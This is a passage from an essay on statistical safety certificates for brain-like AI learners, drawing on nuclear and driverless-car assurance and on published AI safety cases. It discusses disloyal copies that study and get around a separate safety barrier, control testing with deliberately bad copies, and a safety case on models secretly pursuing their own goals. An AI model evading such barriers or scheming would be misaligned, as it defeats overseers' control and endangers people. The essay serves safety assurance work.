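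The British nuclear industry offers a more useful model. In the early 1990s, the designers of the Sizewell B reactor wanted to claim that its software-based protection system would fail at most once in 10,000 times, but experts disagreed about whether the evidence was strong enough. The reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system. A review found that the whole plant would be safe enough if the software failed at most once in 1,000 times, and the regulators accepted that. Later tests supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

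A developer of brain-like AI could likewise add a separate barrier and rely less on the learner's values. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends the same for driverless cars, using safety subsystems that don't depend on machine learning and that engineers can check by conventional methods. If a barrier failed to stop a bad copy 1 time in 100, the 12% chance of a bad copy would become a 0.12% chance of harm. But a bad copy, unlike a reactor, could study the barrier and look for a way around it, so the developer would have to measure the failure rate in tests where capable, deliberately bad copies try to get past the barrier.

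### When the certificate lapses

A certificate applies to specific drives and a specific scale, so changing either requires a new test, even if the change looks like an improvement.

If new chips perform exactly the same calculations in the same order, the learner is the same and the old runs still count. But different chips often round numbers differently, and if the learning process magnifies small differences, a copy trained on the new chips might turn out quite unlike its counterpart on the old ones. This needn't change the failure rate, since random seeds already cause the same kind of variation, but the testers should compare a sample of runs on both kinds of chip.

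Speed matters even if the calculations are identical. A copy that runs ten times faster gets through its certified 20 years in two years, and people seem ten times slower to it. If the tested copies grew up in simulations at human speed, the test didn't cover the kind of upbringing a faster copy has.

Old evidence may keep some of its value after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a driverless car that moves from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer. The developer has to state how confident it is that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old. It can judge this partly by comparing how often risky situations occur in each. To apply this to upbringings with an invented ratio, suppose ten old runs count as much as one new one. The 3,000 old runs would then replace 300 new ones and save $2.1 billion of the $21 billion. The ratio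 could easily be worse for a change of drives, because it is much harder to argue that a new drive is harmless than that summer roads are no more dangerous than icy ones.

### How today's safety cases use numbers

Safety cases for existing AI systems make few statistical claims, and those few have weak support. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) comes closest to the logic of a certificate. It concerns an AI trained through debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge them. The argument depends on keeping the rate of bad answers below a small number ε, using continued training after release, and it works only where a disaster would take many bad actions. A certificate for a brain-like learner can't rely on that condition if one disloyal copy could cause a catastrophe.

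Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the case left severe harm undefined and was unclear about how long it would remain valid. The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, and a certificate for a learning algorithm should specify this too. They weighed the evidence in words rather than probabilities because they considered numerical estimates too subjective.

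In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote a trial safety case for an invented robotics company that wants an AI to write its code. Their top claim set the limit on harm at 1 in 10,000 over three months. They acknowledged in their list of open doubts that they had not derived this number or assessed how confident anyone should be in it. The company would have to validate the system again after any change of model, even from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6.

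They also found a gap that a certificate for a learning algorithm could fill. A company that buys an AI would like a case from the developer that the AI is aligned and so won't cause harm wherever the company uses it. They know of no such case, and each buyer has to build its own controls instead.

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for writing safety cases only when a system is ready for release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. The same objection would apply to a certificate that rested on test results alone. For a brain-like learner, the safety case would have to explain why the designers chose each drive, what went wrong in earlier versions, and why they expect the fixes to hold in lives that the simulations didn't include.
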